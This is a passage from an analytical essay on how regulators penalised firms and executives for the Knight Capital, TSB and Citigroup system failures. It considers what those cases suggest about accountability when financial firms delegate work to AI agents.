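The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring someone to double-check the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed the system responsible without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

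Under the market access rule, Knight's chief executive had to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. More seriously, Knight had never considered in its reviews of its controls whether the router might malfunction. The SEC treated the defective certificate as a violation by the firm, and its order penalised only the firm.

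Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so the threat of such a fine probably gives brokers little extra reason to be careful.

### TSB and its supplier's promise

After TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, it kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB, which decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. SABIS, Sabadell's group of technology companies, would build and run the platform with help from other suppliers.

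TSB moved most of its systems over a weekend in April 2018. The customer data transferred correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

The PRA and the FCA jointly fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England. The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress (Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*). In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620.

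The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator held Abarca personally responsible. He was in charge of TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously run. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to him that it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter relied partly on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, and most of those confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA judged that the letter and confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" and not evidence of completed work.

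Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The board's papers did not include the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' claims, and he didn't ask for an updated confirmation before the bank went ahead. TSB had already moved a few services and had trouble with them, which gave him reason to be cautious, but he did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS.

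The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, or had deliberately broken the rules. He had cooperated with the investigation and been instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017. But the PRA decided his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. An executive can therefore be fined under the Senior Managers Regime for errors of judgement alone.

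Abarca's case is the closest precedent for an executive who buys an agent from a vendor. The PRA said that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and that Abarca could not simply rely on contracts that met its outsourcing rules. By the same reasoning, a bank's head of payments would have a weak defence if they accepted a vendor's statement that its agent was ready without seeing the test results.

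The penalty was modest, at a little over a tenth of Abarca's income for the year. The PRA started with 15 per cent of that income, which was about £777,000, then took off 30 per cent because he settled early.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed that figure into the box for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

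According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the software responded with 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader dismissed most of the warnings without reading them, which the software allowed. Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment two years earlier involved a similar weakness.

Some of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. Hard blocks and other automatic controls stopped $255 billion of the basket before trading began and suspended another $163 billion afterwards. Together, these amounts made up about 94 per cent of the total. An algorithm started selling the rest in small pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

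A limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the order completely. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. It did limit each stock within a basket to $2 billion, and Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million after the incident.

The teams that were supposed to monitor the algorithm did not help. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), one monitoring team was on leave that day, and the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts. Another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

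The PRA took a more serious view because it had repeatedly told Citigroup since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. The bank had also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. After discounts for settling, the PRA fined the bank £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. In their notices, both regulators penalised only the firm.

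The table compares the three cases.

| | Knight Capital | TSB | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The router ran old code | The new banking platform failed | An algorithm sold shares from a mistyped order |
| Cost besides fines | Over $460 million in trading losses | £32.7 million in redress | $48 million in trading losses |
| What could have prevented or reduced the harm | A second check of the installation | Better evidence that the supplier was ready | A limit on the basket's total value |
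| Fines on the firm | $12 million | £48.65 million | £61.6 million |
| Fine on an individual | None in the SEC's order | £81,620 | None in either notice |
| Time from failure to first fine | 14 months | 4 years and 8 months | 2 years |

In all three cases, the regulators found fault mainly with how the firm had designed, tested or supervised its systems. The technician missed a server and the trader used the wrong box, but the regulators concentrated on why one person's mistake could do so much damage.

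### What individuals are penalised for

British regulators penalise individuals, but rarely for failures like these. In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7 million and seven firms a total of £122 million, according to its *Enforcement data*. It also banned people from some or all financial work in 21 cases.

Those figures cover everyone the FCA penalised, including people who were never senior managers. More than three-quarters of its enforcement work concerned financial crime, such as fraud and insider dealing.

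Penalties under the Senior Managers Regime were much rarer in its early years. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* still lists only one penalty, a £642,430 fine in 2018 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. The PRA fined Abarca soon after those seven years ended.

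More recent cases have also been mostly about honesty and disclosure. In October 2026 the FCA banned Jeffrey Dawkins, the former chief executive of Vector Wealth, and fined him almost £270,000 after finding that he had dishonestly acted as a front for a disqualified director who used the company to sell high-risk bonds (Professional Adviser's *FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses* (2026)). The FCA has decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for negligently failing to tell it about three matters (Saunders's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*). That decision is not final because he has referred it to a tribunal (Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*).

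Regulators can more easily show that an executive lied or withheld information than that she supervised software badly, because proving poor supervision requires them to establish what a competent manager would have done. Individuals also have more reason than firms to fight a case, since their careers are at stake, while a firm's fine is paid by its shareholders.

The regime may be working despite the small number of fines, because executives may be more careful when they know they could be fined, and employers can act without a regulator. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left less than five months after the bank's failed IT migration. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation* argues that the FCA relies mainly on firms to hold their own managers accountable, so the greater enforcement risk may fall on the firms.

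Still, the fines alone are a weak deterrent. Suppose an executive earns £800,000 a year and expects a 5 per cent chance of a fine like Abarca's if her agent fails badly. The fine would be about £84,000, so her expected loss from it would be about £4,200, less than two days' pay. Years under investigation and a damaged reputation would probably worry her more.

The FCA wants to be able to impose larger fines on individuals. Umesh (2026) reports in *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* that it proposed changes after tribunal rulings forced it to reduce penalties, including in a later case against Staley.

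Other parts of the regime may become lighter. In October 2026 regulators proposed a large cut in the number of roles that face enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in May, that would remove the statutory requirement for Statements of Responsibilities and let regulators decide when firms need them. These statements matter more when software does the work. Abarca's statement showed that he was responsible for TSB's technology and for the migration, so the PRA didn't have to infer from events who had been in charge.

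### Early cases about AI

In a case that involved AI more directly, the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. She alleged that the company had not tested its AI lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, and that it had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to improve its oversight of the models. As in the earlier cases, the alleged faults were in testing and supervision, and the company paid.

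In April, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete customers' online purchases, but prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. They charged him personally because they believed he had lied about the automation.

Neither case concerns an agent that paid the wrong person or corrupted a company's books. More cases about AI may follow in Britain, where lawyers told Law360 to expect enforcement. But the PRA took five years to fine Abarca, and at that pace a penalty for an agent's failure in 2026 would come in 2031. The small number of cases so far is therefore weak evidence of how well agents are performing.

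### How each view explains these cases

Supporters of delegation can point out that none of the three firms avoided a penalty by blaming its software. Regulators traced each failure to decisions that people had made, and Abarca was held responsible for a platform that another company built. But Knight's certificate complicates their case, because the chief executive was supposed to vouch for the controls by signing it, and he did so without noticing that its wording was wrong.

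Opponents of full autonomy can cite the certificate as an example of accountability in form only. The three cases support Matthias's responsibility gap less well, because in each one somebody could have foreseen and prevented the danger. Knight is a better example of the problem of many hands than of that gap. One employee missed a server, others had reused an old setting or, years earlier, failed to retest Power Peg, and the compliance staff never asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

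The regulators also avoided what Elish warned about, because they did not make the technician or the trader take the blame for everyone else. Employers may have been harsher, since they usually discipline staff in private.

The Citigroup case gives the strongest support for autonomy within limits. Automatic blocks stopped most of a $444 billion mistake, while two monitoring teams contributed nothing. Knight's $2 million limit was useless because no software enforced it. TSB fits this view less well. Moving the bank's systems was a large step and hard to reverse, so this view would leave the decision to people. People did make it, but without good enough evidence.

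TSB compensated its customers years before a regulator decided whether any executive was at fault, which matters for proposals to change liability. Knight's $12 million penalty does not by itself repay the investors who got worse prices when its trades moved 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent.

### Why agents may be harder cases

Conventional software follows its code, so the regulators could trace these failures to the server, the input box and the missing limit, and say which precautions would have prevented them. If an AI agent misreads a contract, investigators might find that it did so despite sensible tests and limits. A regulator would then struggle to show what a reasonable manager would have done differently.

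Executives may also find it harder to meet the standard the PRA applied in Abarca's case. He could have asked SABIS, a company in the same group as his bank, for its test results. Addleshaw Goddard notes that detailed checks may not be realistic when an AI tool is proprietary and opaque. An executive in that position can still test the agent on her own firm's cases or decide not to use it. If she uses it without evidence from the vendor or from her own tests, a regulator can examine that decision without knowing why the agent later failed.

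Knight, TSB and Citigroup also failed visibly. Prices jumped or customers couldn't reach their money, so the firms and their regulators soon knew something was wrong. An agent could overpay the furniture maker's suppliers by 4 per cent for months before anyone noticed. Enforcement cases probably under-represent such errors, which may be more typical of agents in finance departments.

Some of the lessons still apply, however. A vendor's update can change an agent as unexpectedly as the new code changed Knight's router. A controller can receive so many alerts that she stops reading them, and a company can test its invoice agent and its payment software separately without checking how they work together. After TSB, Knight and Citigroup, an executive would struggle to argue that she could not have foreseen these problems.

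Slow investigations could matter more with agents. The SEC took 14 months to explain what Knight's router had done, but it could still establish which code had been on each server. A regulator that took as long to investigate a hosted agent might find that the developer had already withdrawn the model. It would then depend on the records the firm had chosen to keep.
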